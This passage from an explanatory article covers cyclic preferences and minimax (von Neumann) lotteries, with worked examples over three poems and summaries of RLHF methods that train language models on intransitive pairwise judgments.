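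Comparing long works section by section can also favor the wrong one, because a novel can have better chapters than its rival and still be the worse novel. Judging by stated criteria may change the preference itself, as giving reasons did for the students who chose posters.

### Christiano's proposal: treat the comparison as a game

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay republished on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests a way to choose without a schedule or weights. He would rather compare an AI system's actions than rate them, because scores that reflect small improvements are hard to keep consistent. But if the comparisons are cyclic, the system can't simply look for the best action.

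Christiano proposes treating the comparison as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Two players each secretly choose a poem, and a reader picks the one she prefers. A player who always chooses A loses on average to one who always chooses C. A player can avoid this by choosing at random with the right probabilities. These probabilities define the minimax mixture, a lottery over poems that no single poem beats on average.

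The mixture depends on the margins, which are 0.6 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. When three works form a circle, each work's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

A : B : C = 0.2 : 0.4 : 0.6

The lottery therefore chooses A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2. Each poem has an average margin of zero against it:

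- A: 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0
- B: 0.2 × 1/2 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0
- C: 0.4 × 1/6 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0

Bradley-Terry scores tie A and C and put B last, yet the lottery chooses B twice as often as A. This is because B beats C, the poem that the lottery chooses half the time. A's main strength is its large margin over B, which helps less against a lottery that chooses C so often.

A high probability in the mixture therefore isn't a sign of merit. If A beat B 90% of the time instead of 80%, Bradley-Terry would rank A alone in first place. But the lottery would choose A less often, 14% of the time instead of 17%, and C more often, because C beats A.

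Christiano defends the lottery by arguing that nothing it chooses can be robustly improved upon. For any poem it might choose and any proposed replacement, there is some plausible opponent against which the original does better. C beats A, for example, but A does much better than C against B. This guarantee is modest, but it rules out the misprinted copy A*, because the correct version does at least as well as A* against every opponent. With the three critics' votes, the lottery chooses A, B and C a third of the time each.

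He cautions that the mixture may be "the only possibly-sensible solution" and still not be sensible. He was mainly interested in systems that act many times, where a lottery is practical. A magazine that publishes a poem every week could also use one. A jury awarding one prize could draw the winner from the mixture, but it would have trouble explaining why that poem deserved to win.

He also thinks the mixture is usually good enough when the reviewer says only which option is better, not by how much. For the three poems, ignoring the margins changes the lottery to one third each. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the margin gives 15% for A, 32% for B and 53% for C. All three lotteries give each poem a chance, but the probabilities depend on how the organiser measures a win.

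### Training AI on cyclic preferences

AI developers often train a reward model that gives each output a score, then train another model to produce outputs with high scores. Such scores impose transitivity, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a "decisive disadvantage". Several researchers have therefore turned to the minimax mixture, also called a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery.

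Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) train a single system against itself in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The system produces several outputs, a judge compares them in pairs, and each output earns a reward equal to its share of wins. Outputs that win often against what the system currently produces become more common, which changes what later outputs are compared against. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the system's successive versions approaches the minimax mixture. One system is enough because both players in the game have the same options and opposite payoffs, as Christiano had noted.

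With the three poems, B would at first become rarer, because it has the fewest wins. That would hurt A, which relies on beating B, and help C. As C became more common, B would recover. The latest version could keep cycling while the average settled.

In their simplest test, Swamy and colleagues combined three groups with transitive rankings of three options, so that the overall preferences formed a cycle. Their method found the minimax mixture almost exactly for a range of group sizes. A system trained with a reward model usually ended up always choosing one option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model during training.

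They also trained a simulated four-legged robot under a rule that made every final position lose to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so no direction was best. During training, the robot's final position moved round in circles. It covered all directions on average, but at any given time the robot tended to finish in one direction. A developer who kept only the final version could get whichever option was leading when training stopped.

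When the preferences came from a real underlying score, the method usually did as well as the reward model or better. But when Swamy and colleagues reversed some answers at random, it did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks, because a reward model averages out part of the noise. All these tests used simulated preferences over simple options or movements, so they don't show how well the method would work with human taste.

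*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) builds on a procedure by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that can be run without a computer. An urn holds balls, each marked with the name of a poem. At each step, someone draws two balls at random, asks a randomly chosen reader which poem she prefers, relabels the losing ball with the winning poem's name and puts both back. Occasionally, they relabel a ball at random so that no poem disappears for good. Under some technical conditions, the average proportions in the urn approach the minimax mixture.

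In the three-poem example, A gains balls from B at a rate proportional to 0.6 times B's share and loses them to C at a rate proportional to 0.4 times C's share. A's gains and losses balance when there are three balls for C to every two for B, the same ratio as in the mixture. Readers compare two poems at a time, as in a knockout, but the result doesn't depend on a schedule of matches.

Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Their training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, so it aims at a compromise between the minimax mixture and the original model. They compared each pair of trained models 1,000 times, which makes each win rate accurate to within about three percentage points. This at least avoids judging the models by the kind of score the method was designed to replace.

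*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there are no ties, the game guarantees that the model will always give the response that beats every other, if one exists. Otherwise the model will choose at random between responses in the top cycle. For a broad class of payoffs, these properties depend only on which response wins each comparison, so small errors in the estimated margins don't affect them unless they reverse a majority.

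The guarantee about a single winner also limits how well the mixture can represent different tastes. If there are only two poems and 51% of readers prefer one of them, the lottery chooses that poem every time. This leaves 49% of readers unsatisfied, which is close to the result Swamy and colleagues object to in reward models, that they can leave half the population unsatisfied. The minimax mixture spreads its choices because of cycles, not because people disagree. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth way of turning preferences into payoffs can guarantee that the game's only solution matches a chosen target, such as a mixture that gives each response its share of support.

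### Several criteria at once

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the game to a judge who compares two responses on several criteria, each of which may have its own cycles. They want a model that does well even on its worst criterion, but the minimax theorem, which makes the simple game work, no longer holds.

Suppose poem P always wins on sound and poem Q always wins on imagery. A player commits to a lottery over the two poems, then her opponent chooses both a poem and the criterion. If she picks P and Q equally often, the opponent can choose P and sound, and she will win only 25% of the time. No other lottery guarantees her more. But if the opponent has to choose a poem first, the player can copy it and win 50% of the time on either criterion. With a single criterion, she could guarantee 50% whoever went first.

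Zhang and colleagues deal with this by keeping the opponent close to the original model and training against whichever criterion is currently weakest. Their method, PROSPER, still trains only one model. They tested it on a seven-billion-parameter language model, using an AI judge and a checklist for each prompt. A typical checklist breaks the request into several requirements.

On new prompts, the judge preferred PROSPER's responses to the original model's about three quarters of the time. It preferred them about two thirds of the time to those of a rival method, RLCF, which combines the checklist scores using fixed weights. However, this was the judge that PROSPER had trained with, so part of the advantage could come from learning its habits. A different AI judge scored the models on two standard tests:

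| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall judgment | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with separate criteria | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER did better than RLCF on both tests, but using separate criteria clearly helped only on Arena-Hard. PROSPER's advantage over RLCF also may not come from handling cycles. RLCF's judge scores each response on its own, while PROSPER's judge compares responses in pairs, and pairwise comparison could help even if preferences were transitive.

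Zhang and colleagues also counted cycles in the judge's preferences on 100 prompts. Judging each checklist item separately produced fewer cycles than asking for one overall verdict, but some remained. Mixing criteria therefore probably causes some, but not all, of the cycles.

### Which errors can repeated comparisons correct?

The two usual precautions are to ask about each pair several times and to show it in both orders. They deal with different problems:

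| Source of the problem | Asking again in the same order | Showing both orders equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Corrects most of them | Helps only by adding answers |
| Advantage of one position | Makes the biased result more certain | Largely removes it |
| A real cycle | Makes the schedule more decisive | Has no effect |
| A misleading label or question | Makes the biased result more certain | Has no effect |

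In a knockout tournament, one mistaken judgment can eliminate the best entry. Suppose the best of 64 poems has a 90% chance of winning each match. It needs six wins in a row, so it wins the tournament only 53% of the time. If three independent readers decide each match by majority, its chance rises to 97% per match and 84% overall, but the tournament requires 189 judgments instead of 63.

If a misleading label reduces the best poem's chance of winning a match to 40% with one reader, a majority vote of three readers will reduce it further, to 35%. Swapping the poems' positions won't help either. The organiser would have to remove the label or ask a different question.

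Zhang and colleagues' judge normally rates each pair in both orders and averages five answers. If the same settings applied to the 100 prompts, position effects and random variation are unlikely to explain most of the remaining cycles. If an organiser still finds a cycle after such precautions, more answers to the same questions won't remove it. She can rerun the knockout with a different schedule to see whether the winner changes, report the cycle, or choose a rule for breaking it before she knows which work the rule will favour.
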